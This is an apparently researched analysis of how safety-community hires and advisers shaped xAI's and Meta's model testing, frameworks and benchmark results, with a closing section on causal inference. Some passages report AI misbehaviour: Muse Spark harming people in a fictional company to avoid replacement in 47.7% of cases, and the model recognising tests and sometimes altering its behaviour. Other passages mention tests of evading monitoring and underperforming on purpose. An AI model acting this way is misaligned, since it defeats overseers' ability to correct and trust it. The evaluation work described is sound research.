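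It is harder to tell whether xAI did this work before or after the departures. The company says it evaluated the model throughout training, and some of that may have happened while Mu was still there. It also reused its refusal questions from the Grok 4 card. But xAI almost certainly built its audit after Mu's announcement, because Anthropic didn't release Petri 2.0 until 2026. Grok 4's score on VCT, an older test, also changed from 60% in the August card to 55% in the April card, so xAI had either rerun the test or changed how it scored the answers.

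There are signs of haste too. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than humans on CloningScenarios, a part of LAB-Bench about genetic cloning, but in its own results the model scored 67% and humans scored 60%. The statement would have been true of Grok 4, which scored 45%, so someone may have copied it from older text without checking.

### The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

Grok 4.5 is a clearer case. Its main training data run up to January 2026, so xAI cannot have tested the finished model before Mu announced his departure, and very probably tested it after Ba left in February. xAI, by then trading as SpaceXAI, released the model on 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as the company's first release since going public and buying Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. The news site Forkast complained that the model had come out with no model card or safety results. SpaceXAI's *Model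 Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 is dated 14 July, six days after the release, compared with six weeks for Grok 4.

SpaceXAI published the next card, its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, on 12 August, the same day it released the model. Five days later, the company corrected several of the results, including the one for MASK.

| Test | Grok 4, Aug 2025 | Grok 4.20, Apr 2026 | Grok 4.5, Jul 2026 | Grok 4.6, Aug 2026 |
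| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCT | 60% | 54% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| WMDP, biology | 87% | 91% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| MASK, share of lies | 43% | 27% | 0.67% (new scoring) | 1.90% (new scoring) |
| Cybench | 43% | 53% | Absent | Absent |
| AgentHarm | Reported | 30% harmful compliance | Absent | Absent |
| MakeMeSay | Reported | 8% wins | Absent | Absent |
| Audit based on Petri | Absent | Reported | Absent | Absent |

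The drop in MASK scores seems to come mostly from a change of method. Under what xAI calls MASK-Rectified, an answer no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is defensible, because many MASK items give the model a part to play, such as the zoo's marketing assistant. But xAI didn't publish scores under the old method as well, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement is real. In July it also called the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", although its December framework had still set a limit.

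xAI expanded its biology and hacking tests. It replaced Cybench with CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, and in August it added CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks web applications. It also wrote its own biology tests, including a companion to VCT and a set of borderline research questions called BioUseBench. By August, ten of the tests and attack methods named in the safety sections came from other organisations, and Hendrycks had co-written three of them.

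xAI published much less testing for loss of control in August than in April. The April card included the Petri audit, an outside check for scheming and a measure of overconfidence. In August, xAI reported only MASK-Rectified and a sycophancy test under the heading of behaviour. It may have continued the audits without publishing them.

None of the three cards reports an uplift trial. xAI mainly kept the exams, which are the easiest kind of test to pass on. The cards are poor evidence about whether the company kept any of Mu and Kim's practical know-how after they left.

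### Outside testers after April

xAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 to test its hacking ability. In the model card, xAI reports that they confirmed its own results, but doesn't name them. In the same card, it thanks fourteen organisations by name, nearly all of which tested Grok on things like coding, legal work and mechanical design. xAI quietly removed the UK AI Security Institute from the Grok 4 card, which suggests that some testers of dangerous capabilities may prefer to stay anonymous.

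One outside tester, LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, did publish under its own name. It tested Grok 4.6 on ordinary research tasks and on 46 that looked ordinary but hid a hazard, for instance in a mislabelled data file. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok refused 59.2% of the disguised tasks and completed 64.8% of the ordinary ones, and that no other model exceeded 50% on both. LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model's own reasoning, while other companies' models relied mostly on separate filters.

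This result was good compared with competitors' results, but Grok still failed to refuse about two in five hazardous tasks. The same model had refused 100% of the dangerous biology questions in xAI's own test, which were evidently much easier to recognise as dangerous. LatchBio published its analysis almost three weeks after Grok 4.6 came out, so it could not have affected the decision to release the model.

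xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a larger base model and an "entirely new safeguard stack", and Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, relayed the company's claim to have set records on LatchBio's benchmark and on HackerBench, an in-house hacking test. The score on LatchBio's benchmark was 62.4%, while Grok 4.6 had averaged 62.1%, so the new safeguards seem to have made little difference there. The launch post has no scores for VCT, WMDP or MASK and no link to a card. Since the base model was new, the scores for Grok 4.6 cannot stand in for them.

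### The June 2026 framework

The framework that took effect on 30 June contains no named tests, numerical thresholds or outside testing partners. The limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions and the limit on lying are gone, as are the testing partners SecureBio, RAND and EBRC. xAI now says it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" to measure how far its models could help with weapons of mass destruction.

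Someone removed at least one of the names by hand. In December, xAI wrote that it built outside standards into its benchmarks, for example by aligning WMDP with what biosecurity experts agree on. The June text keeps that sentence without the example and has a double space in its place. The reference to the Frontier Model Forum is also gone from the passage.

Much of the new material follows the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. xAI took the four areas of risk (weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation) from the code, along with long lists of possible methods, including "human uplift studies". It now promises to assess its models fully at least once a year and to release them only if their level of risk is acceptable. The second promise is stronger on paper than anything in the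 2025 versions, but xAI does not say what level is acceptable, so an outsider could hardly ever show that xAI had broken it.

In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI claims that the model scores below the safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge that its framework defines, but the published framework does not define any. The model scored 67.4% on VCT, so any threshold above its score would be far higher than the 15% that xAI gave as an example in February 2025. xAI also concludes that the model offers limited help to "an already-trained actor", but this does not cover beginners, who are the focus of most companies' thresholds.

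The thresholds may exist in a version of the framework that only regulators have seen. The Code calls for companies to define measurable tiers of risk and give their full framework to the EU's AI Office, but allows them to publish only a summary. xAI mentions risk tiers in the June text without listing them.

### Habit, decline or law

The April card was richer than the ones Mu's team produced, which suggests that testing at xAI did not depend on him. xAI cut back its loss-of-control tests between April and July, at least four months after his announcement, so the cuts are hard to blame on his departure. They could still reflect the loss of someone less well known. It is unclear who runs the testing now. xAI's *Trust & Safety* page says that the company is hiring safety researchers and is in touch with the wider safety community, but it gives no names, and the cards don't list their authors.

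Habit is a fairly good explanation for why xAI kept running the biology exams. It reported VCT and WMDP scores in July and August, although its framework had just stopped mentioning either test and no law requires them by name. The remaining staff presumably had the code and earlier scores for comparison. But new staff might have chosen the same exams anyway, since other large developers use them and Hendrycks was probably still available to recommend them.

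The law better explains the framework. xAI issued the December version on the last day before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, and the June version about a month before the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers under the AI Act. These laws may also have made the text vaguer. Under Senate Bill 53, a regulator can enforce every number in a published framework. xAI had already released one model that exceeded its limit on lying, so its lawyers had good reason to want that limit removed.

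Legal duties do not fully explain the cards, though. California requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the model's release, and the card for Grok 4.5 appears to have come six days late. If lawyers had taken over the process at xAI, the card would probably have been on time.

The most likely account is that xAI kept using the exams out of habit, while the framework became a legal document and the work on loss of control either declined or went out of public view. The evidence for this is only moderate, because so much else changed at the same time. The SpaceX purchase and the sale of shares to the public both happened in the first half of 2026, and a listed company has its own reasons to be careful about what it promises in writing. Cursor's staff also helped build Grok 4.5 and may have contributed some of the new tests.

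### Evidence that would separate the explanations

xAI's internal records of who ran each test, and when, would settle most of this. Kim's lawsuit may bring some of them out, though mainly for the period before September 2025. The documents that xAI has given to the AI Office would show whether it still has thresholds and whether it still audits its models for scheming.

Outsiders could also look at how xAI tests models that the law doesn't cover. California's rules apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and a small coding model may fall below that threshold. If xAI tests such models as thoroughly as its large ones, it is doing so out of habit or conviction, but if it tests only where a statute requires it, it is testing because of the law.

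If xAI was among the companies Hendrycks stopped advising in November 2026, it has only just become possible to compare its testing before and after he left. WMDP would be a poor test of his influence, because scores are so close to the maximum that any company might reasonably stop using it. VCT would be a better one, because Grok still gets about a third of it wrong and competitors still use it. xAI would therefore have little technical reason to drop it from the next few model cards.

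## Which other developers took in people from the safety community?

Meta is a second example after xAI, with more people involved and better documentation. Between June and September 2025 it hired a new chief AI officer, the head of a testing laboratory, and a researcher who had worked at the Center for AI Safety. The following spring it published by far its most detailed account of testing a model for severe risks. Meta had run such tests before any of them arrived, so they may have changed how it tests, but they did not introduce the testing.

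### The route through Scale AI

Scale AI sells training data, but it had helped the Center for AI Safety write several tests. Its founder, Alexandr Wang, and its head of research, Summer Yue, co-wrote the WMDP paper, and Yue also co-wrote MASK. In March 2025 Wang published a paper on superintelligence and national security with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Hendrycks, who was advising Scale by then. Wang probably doesn't count as a member of the safety community, but he knew some of its members well.

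*Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025. Meta's official biography, *Alexandr Wang*, says Wang joined that month as the company's first chief AI officer, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, joined to lead it with him. Fortune (2025) reported that Friedman was a Scale investor who had co-hosted Scale's 2023 security summit and had sat on a Meta advisory group for a year. Meta therefore had a connection to Scale before the deal.

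Yue followed in July. TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025) describes her new job as work on alignment and safety. IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue* gives her title as director, and a timeline on the same site lists her at Google from 2018 and, from November 2023, at Scale, where she founded SEAL, a lab that evaluates AI models. Neither source is strong, and the first misspells her name, but Meta's April 2026 safety report lists her as its contact. SEAL ranked models on private question sets, so Yue came to Meta with experience running unpublished tests.

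Zifan Wang is the clearest link to the safety community. The Org, a business directory, lists him as a research engineer at the Center for AI Safety, then head of SEAL, and since September 2025 a research scientist at Meta working on safety and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). He had also co-written HarmBench with Norman Mu, who led xAI's safety team in 2025.

He is on the author list of Meta's report, which the news aggregator PulseAugur reproduces. The list begins with Cristina Menghini, another co-author of MASK, and includes a Nathaniel Li, who is probably the Nathaniel Li who was first author of the WMDP paper. Others on the list had been at Meta longer and already knew a good deal about testing. Ivan Evtimov, for instance, was publishing on the security of AI agents there before the Scale deal.

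Wang's arrival looks more like Samsung's experience with Im-Sung Lee than like the acquisition of a team, because Scale continued as a separate company. At Samsung, one senior person joined and people he could vouch for followed. Unlike Lee, Wang had formal authority from the first day.

### What Meta tested before they arrived

In July 2024 Meta reported uplift trials on its Llama 3 models. Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with only the internet and some with Llama as well. Meta found no significant advantage for the teams with Llama. A similar trial on hacking, with 62 of its own staff, had much the same result. xAI has never reported this expensive kind of test. Meta ran its trials a year before Wang arrived.

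Meta published its first safety framework on 3 February 2025, four months before the Scale deal. The Center for AI Policy welcomed the framework in *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025) but pointed out that it was not entirely voluntary, because Meta had promised in Seoul to set out which risks it would consider intolerable.

Meta was also using some of the tests in its 2026 reports before the people from the safety community arrived. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes BioDesign Tools, a set of computational biology tasks that Meta developed with Faculty, a British AI company. In one task the model gets a virus's genetic sequence and has to identify the protein that binds to a host cell. Meta collected the software for these tasks and first used them in early 2025.

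After people from the safety community joined Meta, the largest visible change was in what the company published, more than in what it tested. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the model card covered chemical and biological weapons in a short passage without scores. A year later, the Muse Spark report ran to more than 150 pages.

### The frameworks of 2025 and 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaced the 2025 version ten months after Wang joined. Its change log is unusually frank:

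| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Main standard | Model would "uniquely enable" an attack | Model would "substantially contribute" to one |
| If risk is critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| If risk is high | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Numerical limits | None | Examples for hacking, biology, honesty and misbehaviour |
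| Who decides | No named post | Chief AI Officer; Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Report on each major model | Not promised | Promised |

The new risk threshold is easier for a model to reach. Muse Spark, Meta's first model under the framework, scored about as well on biology as competing models, so under the old wording Meta could have argued that the model enabled nothing unique. Under the new wording, Meta rated it "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards.

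The consequences sound softer in Meta's 2026 text than in its 2025 one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July ranking of nine companies, lists Meta among those that had weakened or dropped a pledge to pause. The change is probably smaller than the labels suggest. In 2025 Meta promised to stop development only if it could not mitigate a critical risk, and the 2026 text still makes further development conditional on working safeguards. But the 2026 summary table also allows development when catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which gives Meta more room than the 2025 wording did.

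The limits for hacking show how the new system works. A model first tries simple challenges, such as breaking into a single weakly defended machine, with ten attempts at each. If it solves under 75% in every category, Meta needs no harder test. If it does better in any category, Meta treats it as high risk until it has been through realistic attacks on whole networks. The first bar is low. With p as the chance of success on one attempt, and assuming independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is

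1 − (1 − p)^10

which reaches 75% when p is only about 13%. That is sensible for an alarm whose purpose is to trigger closer inspection.

Muse Spark solved 65.4% of Cybench on single attempts but none of the ten scenarios in a harder test of long attacks, and Meta rated its hacking risk moderate or lower. Three months later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reported that the updated model scored 92.9% on Cybench and that Meta could no longer rule out high risk. Meta released that model with extra safeguards against hacking. Outsiders cannot check whether those safeguards were sufficient, but a test result changed what Meta said it had to do, whereas most of xAI's published results led to no such change.

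The other limits are looser. On BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology requests from SecureBio, a model must refuse or otherwise respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when the tester uses known tricks to get round the safeguards. Muse Spark's deployed system scored 98.0% without the tricks. On MASK, a model must score at least 40% for honesty. Muse Spark scored 89.1%, and all the models Meta used for comparison would also have passed, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44.1%. If Meta and xAI counted lies the same way, Meta's limit would allow more lying than xAI's 2025 frameworks did.

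Muse Spark came closer to Meta's limit on Agentic Misalignment, a test Anthropic published in 2025. The test puts the model to work in a fictional company and gives it a motive to harm someone, such as avoiding replacement. Meta's limit is harmful behaviour in 50% of cases. Muse Spark reached 47.7%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0%. Meta published the limit and the model within the same month, so it very probably knew the score when it set the limit. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1%, which suggests that the staff treated the earlier result as a fault to fix even though it was within the limit.

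### Who wrote the tests and who checked them

The Center for AI Safety and its partners supplied a good part of Meta's biology testing, as they had at xAI:

| Test | Source | Later Meta staff among its authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VCT and two companion tests, on molecular biology and human pathogens | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Probably Li, for VCT |
| WMDP | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and others | Alexandr Wang, Yue, probably Li |
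| MASK | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Yue, Menghini |
| ABC Bench, BioTIER | SecureBio | None known |
| LAB-Bench | FutureHouse | None known |
| CyberGym | University of California, Berkeley | Dawn Song |
| BioDesign Tools, High-Risk Bottlenecks | Meta and Faculty | Built with existing Meta staff |

Meta could have started using the tests in the third column even if these people had not joined. WMDP and MASK were public by March 2025, and several competitors had used them. Meta could have got VCT from SecureBio, one of its consultants. Meta reported results on CyberGym in April 2026, two months before Song joined the company.

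The bottleneck tests are harder to explain as something Meta downloaded. Specialists from Meta, Faculty and elsewhere mapped how an attacker might make and use a chemical or biological weapon, then picked out the steps where attackers tend to get stuck. They wrote 44 tasks, 15 on chemical threats, 16 on biological ones and 13 on matters such as planning and secrecy. Meta ran them on an isolated computer cluster because the questions were dangerous.

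To keep refusals from lowering the scores, Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without the usual training to refuse. That version still refused fairly often, so the testers rewrote its instructions and asked for complete procedures. A second AI model then marked the answers against experts' scoring guides. Muse Spark's answers scored as possibly or likely enabling on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, compared with 8 for the best open model. Meta admits that the experts disagreed about the task design, the marking, and what score would matter in practice.

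A newcomer might bring this sort of know-how about elicitation. The dates allow for it, since the designers checked candidate tasks against models released before 2026 and so were probably at work in late 2025 or early 2026. But Meta had been working with Faculty since before the arrivals, and it credits consultants from Faculty, Deloitte, SecureBio and a firm called Frontier Design who have decades of experience in biodefence. Meta can afford to buy some of the expertise that xAI would have had to get from a friend. Oddly, given the trials of 2024, Meta's list of chemical and biological tests for Muse Spark has no uplift trial.

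Apollo Research, a nonprofit that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested Muse Spark independently and found that it recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta then ran its own check, in which Muse Spark's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 19.8% of samples from public tests but only 2.0% from internal ones. In 3 of 20 evaluations, there was some evidence that this suspicion affected the model's behaviour. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities, but the finding makes a good score on a well-known public test such as MASK less reassuring.

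Meta also reports results on Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark, which tests resistance to requests that threaten public safety. Meta calls the benchmark third-party, but it owned almost half of Scale and employed its founder, so that result deserves less weight than Apollo's.

### How much the law and the industry explain

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, between Meta's two frameworks. Meta now counts any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations as a frontier model, essentially the statute's figure. Its staff can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", wording that closely follows the law. Meta also promises to send authorities summaries of risks from internal use, which the law requires. Meta's lawyers would have written much of this regardless of who ran the laboratory.

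The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* described an emerging industry consensus on which risks a framework should cover, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum published it on 18 June 2025, the month Wang joined Meta, which was already a member.

Senate Bill 53 and Meta's old framework do not fully explain the new one. The law does not require a company to report a score on MASK, build 44 tasks about weapons or publish an embarrassing result about harmful behaviour. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the new framework as building on the old one, which is fair for the cyber and biological parts. The chapter on loss of control more plausibly reflects the newcomers' influence. It includes tests of whether a model can evade monitoring or underperform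 on purpose, and several of the people who came through Scale had worked on honesty and the safety of AI agents.

Wang seems to take that risk seriously. In November 2026 he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Newsweek). He also called for the industry to leave its "default path", though Meta was still trying to build superintelligence under his direction.

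Wang can stop a release, whereas Hendrycks and Mu could only advise or test. Under the 2026 framework, the chief AI officer and the director assign each model's risk level, and the chief AI officer must approve deployment. The drawback is that Wang is also responsible for getting competitive models out. The framework does not name the director, though Yue is a likely candidate. The director reports to Wang, so Wang would probably prevail in a disagreement.

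The Future of Life Institute moved Meta from sixth place to fourth in July 2026, with a grade of D+. It praised the extra detail in the framework but asked for a way to audit it. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the ranking does not reflect the report on Muse Spark 1.1.

### Virtue AI and recruits from competitors

In June 2026, Meta hired three founders of Virtue AI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* that they were to improve Meta's internal testing. Hale (2026) reported in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* that Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-founded Virtue, became Meta's vice-president of AI research the same month. Virtue specialized in security, which only partly overlaps with the safety community's concerns.

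Meta soon ended the arrangement, saying in early October that it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue. A spokesman blamed clashing work styles and told Gold that the arrangement "didn’t work out as planned" (*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026). It is unclear whether Song was among those let go.

Meta published its report on Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, two weeks after news of the three hires, so most of the testing must have been finished when they arrived. They had barely three months after that to change anything. A count of hires would add three links to Meta for 2026, but it would be wrong to expect much from them.

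The superintelligence lab's first recruits also included seven researchers from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. All three companies have strong safety teams, but nothing in Jackson's account suggests these recruits worked on them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, searched research papers for the most-cited names and wanted people who could build better models. Someone who designed training methods at Anthropic may know its safety policy only about as well as an outsider who has read it carefully.

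### Links at other developers

The table separates people from what their companies published. A framework alone does not prove that a company ran any particular test.

| Developer | Person and date | Origin | Role | Testing before | Testing after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Alexandr Wang, June 2025 | Scale AI | Chief AI Officer | Uplift trials, 2024; framework, February 2025 | New framework and long reports, 2026 |
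| Meta | Summer Yue, July 2025 | Google, Scale AI | Alignment and safety | As above | As above |
| Meta | Zifan Wang, September 2025 | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | Research scientist | As above | As above |
| Meta | Three Virtue AI founders, June 2026 | Virtue AI | Internal testing | Muse Spark report | Stay too short to judge |
| Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman, March 2024 | DeepMind, Inflection AI | Head of Microsoft AI | White House commitments, 2023 | Framework, February 2025 |
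| Amazon | Pieter Abbeel, August 2024 | Berkeley, Covariant | Robotics, later AI models | White House commitments, 2023 | Framework and detailed tests, 2025 |
| Character.AI | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, date unclear | MIT | Adviser | No known framework | No known framework |
| Cohere | Not established | | | | Framework, February 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Not established | | | | Framework by December 2025 |
| G42, NAVER, Magic | Not established | | | | Frameworks by March 2025 |

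"Not established" means the question is still open. These companies together employ thousands of people, and some may well have trained or worked at safety organisations without the news reporting it.

The other two named executives are weak evidence that new hires brought safety testing into their companies. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and has written at length about the dangers of AI, but Microsoft hired him to build products. Microsoft had also been OpenAI's main partner since 2019, which gave its staff another way to learn about testing. Abbeel was a professor associated with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which researches AI safety. He joined Amazon with a robotics company, and there is no particular reason to think he shaped Amazon's tests for weapons.

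The head of Cohere's research laboratory dismissed talk of extinction in 2023, yet the company published a safety framework in February 2025. The March 2025 edition of METR's survey (METR, 2025) covers Cohere alongside G42 of the United Arab Emirates, NAVER of South Korea and the American coding company Magic. All four signed the Seoul commitments, though Magic did so after the summit. The timing fits the Paris deadline much better than anyone's change of job.

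### Testing without a known link, and links without testing

Amazon is the best candidate for the first kind of mismatch. In 2025 it tested whether its Nova Premier model could help with weapons, hacking and automated AI research. It used question sets, expert red teams and uplift studies, a broader range of methods than xAI has reported with Hendrycks as an adviser. If Abbeel does not count, Amazon did this testing without a prominent link to the safety community. But it had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic since 2023, so it was hardly working in isolation. A less visible employee could also have done what Hendrycks may have done at xAI.

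Meta's 2024 trials are clearer evidence because interpreting them requires no assumption about another company. Everyone in the table who joined Meta did so after the trials. But some of the staff who designed them may already have had ties to the safety community, and Meta had made safety commitments at the White House the previous summer.

Character.AI is the simplest example of a company whose link to the safety community did not bring in safety testing. Its adviser Hadfield-Menell studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want, and the company makes chatbots that play characters. It has no known safety framework for catastrophic risks. In 2024 it began using other companies' models and largely stopped building large ones of its own, so an adviser would have had little reason to suggest a virology exam. Its best-known safety problems concern its chatbots' effect on teenagers, and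 good advice would presumably start there.

Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French company Mistral in 2023, came from DeepMind, which had a large safety team, but he had worked on its general research staff. Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments, as its competitors did. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last, gave it an F for risk assessment and was still asking it to publish a full safety framework. The institute also complained that Mistral's leaders play down the risks. Apparently neither Mensch's background nor the public commitments were enough while the people in charge thought safety tests unnecessary.

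## Do links between people spoil comparisons between companies?

Anthropic has strong ties to the safety community and tests its models extensively, while Mistral has weak ties and tests little. This is a developer-level comparison, meaning an argument or ranking that treats each company as a separate case. The community would look like the reason for the testing if only companies with strong ties tested, but xAI and Meta, which lack strong ties, also test. A sceptic can argue that testing would have arisen without the community, because any large company worries about lawsuits, regulators and its reputation.

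Hendrycks's advisory role at xAI weakens this argument. He has advised the company since its launch, so its tests do not show what a company does without an adviser from the community. They also do not show that having one led to the testing, since xAI might have tested anyway.

As an invented example, suppose that if the sceptic is right and testing arises by itself, a large developer tests with 90% probability, whether or not it has an adviser. If testing instead depends on the community, a developer tests with 80% probability when it has an adviser and 10% when it has none. Testing by a company without an adviser is then nine times as likely on the sceptic's theory as on the other (0.9 / 0.1). For a company with an adviser, such as xAI, the ratio is only about 1.1 (0.9 / 0.8), so its testing is almost no evidence for either theory. Meta's uplift trials of 2024 are still a good example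 for the sceptic, because Meta ran them before anyone arrived from Scale AI.

### One adviser, three roles

Statisticians draw such problems as causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the first influences the second. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2014) gives the standard terms. The same adviser can have different roles in different diagrams, depending on the researcher's question.

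If a researcher asks whether the safety community spread testing to other companies, the adviser is a mediator, a step through which a cause produces its effect. The community can influence the adviser, who then influences the company's tests. It can also influence the tests without him, such as through published question sets. *Causal mediation analysis*, a guide to these methods, calls the part of the effect that passes through the mediator the natural indirect effect and the rest the natural direct effect. The total effect includes both, so a researcher who excludes companies with advisers leaves out the indirect effect, which may be most of what the community achieved.

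A researcher might use xAI as the untreated case, the company that shows what happens without the community. In the ideal diagram, one arrow runs from Anthropic's ties to Anthropic's tests, another runs from xAI's ties (or lack of them) to xAI's tests, and nothing connects the two halves. Hendrycks adds an arrow from the community to xAI's tests. This is a spillover, an influence that reaches cases meant to serve as the untreated comparison. If he made xAI test more, the two companies look more alike than they would have without him, and the gap between them understates the community's effect.

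Researchers who study spillover also use the terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect", but *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* warns that the terms have different meanings in mediation research. An indirect effect in mediation passes through an intermediate step, while in spillover research it is the effect of other people's treatment on someone, whatever treatment that person received.

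The researcher might instead ask whether a written safety framework makes a company test. Companies with a framework seem to test more, so the diagram has an arrow from the framework to the tests. But an adviser may both help draft the framework and press the staff to run the tests, which adds an arrow from the adviser to each. The adviser is then a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so distorts the comparison. Ogburn and VanderWeele call the route from the framework back to the adviser and on to the tests a backdoor path. To block it, the researcher would have to compare companies whose advisers were alike.

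This could easily have happened at xAI, where Hendrycks had been advising for nineteen months when the first draft of the company's framework appeared. The people who came to Meta through Scale could not have influenced Meta's first framework, which was already four months old when Wang arrived.

Studies of linked companies should therefore hold advisers constant when they examine frameworks, but not when they examine the community's whole influence.

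### The no-interference assumption

Most methods for estimating a cause's effect assume no interference, meaning that each case's outcome depends only on its own treatment. This assumption fails for vaccines, because vaccinating one person can protect another. In 2008, the biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran worked out what researchers can still estimate when the assumption fails. They let each person's outcome depend on everyone's treatment and split the total effect into two parts.

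For AI companies, write Y(own, others) for the share of companies that test. The first number is 1 if a company has ties to the community and 0 if it has none, and the second number does the same for the other companies. Then

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

The first bracket is the effect of a company's own ties, and the second is the spillover from other companies' ties. Comparing Anthropic with a weakly tied company measures, at best, only the first. The sceptic's claim is about Y(0,0), the share of companies that would test if none of them had ties to the community. At least one company has had such ties for as long as companies have published frameworks, so Y(0,0) has not been observed in that period.

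Ogburn and VanderWeele distinguish three ways in which one case can affect another, and all three seem to occur among AI companies:

- In direct interference, the treatment given to one case acts on another. The researchers behind VCT, the virology test, sent their results to all the major developers, so work that helped one company could help its competitors too.
- In contagion, one case's outcome affects another's. xAI's first draft named much the same biology tests as OpenAI's earlier system card.
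- In allocational interference, the treatment puts cases into groups whose members then influence each other. Companies in the Frontier Model Forum share VCT among themselves.

The safety community can influence a company without an adviser, though some of its influence does depend on one. METR, a nonprofit from that community, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. Every developer that has written a framework since then has used that idea, whether or not it employed anyone from the community. Cohere and NAVER have no known links to the community through individual people, but their frameworks are still weak evidence about what companies would do on their own.

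Researchers can sometimes still make a valid comparison if people influence each other only within separate groups, such as villages far apart. *Estimating the total treatment effect in randomized experiments with unknown network structure* explains that this approach fails in a highly connected network, and that the error grows with the number of links between groups. Strongly and weakly tied AI companies are not much like distant villages. Meta's superintelligence lab, for example, recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in its first weeks.

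Ogburn and VanderWeele note that when cases within a group affect one another, the effective sample size is the number of separate groups. If every large AI company can influence every other, there is only one group, so adding a tenth or twentieth company to the table gives much less new evidence than it appears to. This would be true even if Hendrycks had never written to xAI.

### Companies that want an adviser

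A company that already plans to test its models has more reason to take on a safety adviser than one that thinks testing is a waste of time. Hendrycks emailed xAI first, but xAI could have ignored him. Companies with advisers may therefore test more than others even if the advisers change nothing.

Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) uses a question parents ask to explain why influence between friends is hard to distinguish from other causes: "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him. He might also jump because they became friends through a shared love of jumping off bridges, or because they met through roller coasters and share a taste for thrills that nobody has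 measured. Or both boys might jump because the bridge is collapsing.

Each of these explanations could apply to xAI. Hendrycks may have persuaded the company to test. Musk had been worried about dangerous AI for years, so the company may have taken on Hendrycks and tested its models for the same reason. Hendrycks and the company may also both have been responding to the same outside events, such as the Seoul summit. xAI would have tested less without Hendrycks only in the first case.

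Shalizi and Thomas prove that researchers cannot use records of ties and behaviour to separate influence from hidden similarity without making strong assumptions. A company's openness to testing affects both whether it gets an adviser and whether it tests, so companies with advisers would be more likely to test even if the advisers had no influence. Collecting more facts about each company helps only if those facts capture its openness, and outsiders can rarely tell what a company's founders intended before they met an adviser.

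The distortion can be large. Imagine twenty weakly tied companies, ten of them open to testing and ten indifferent. With or without an adviser, 80% of the open companies test and 20% of the indifferent ones do. Eight open companies and two indifferent ones take an adviser. On average, 68% of the companies with an adviser will test, compared with 32% of those without, a difference of 36 percentage points even though the advisers had no effect.

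Tests travelled from the Center for AI Safety to xAI and apparently not the other way, but direction alone does not settle the matter. Earlier researchers had used a similar argument about friendship. They reasoned that if one person names another as a friend but is not named in return, influence should flow mainly from the person named. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of 400 people 5,000 times, with hidden similarity but no influence. In about 77% of the runs, the results were still lopsided in the direction that researchers had taken as a sign of influence.

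The history of particular tests is better evidence of influence. Similar worries could explain why xAI decided to test, but not how its first draft cited the Center's unfinished work. This suggests that links between people influenced which tests xAI named, though it is uncertain whether they influenced its decision to test.

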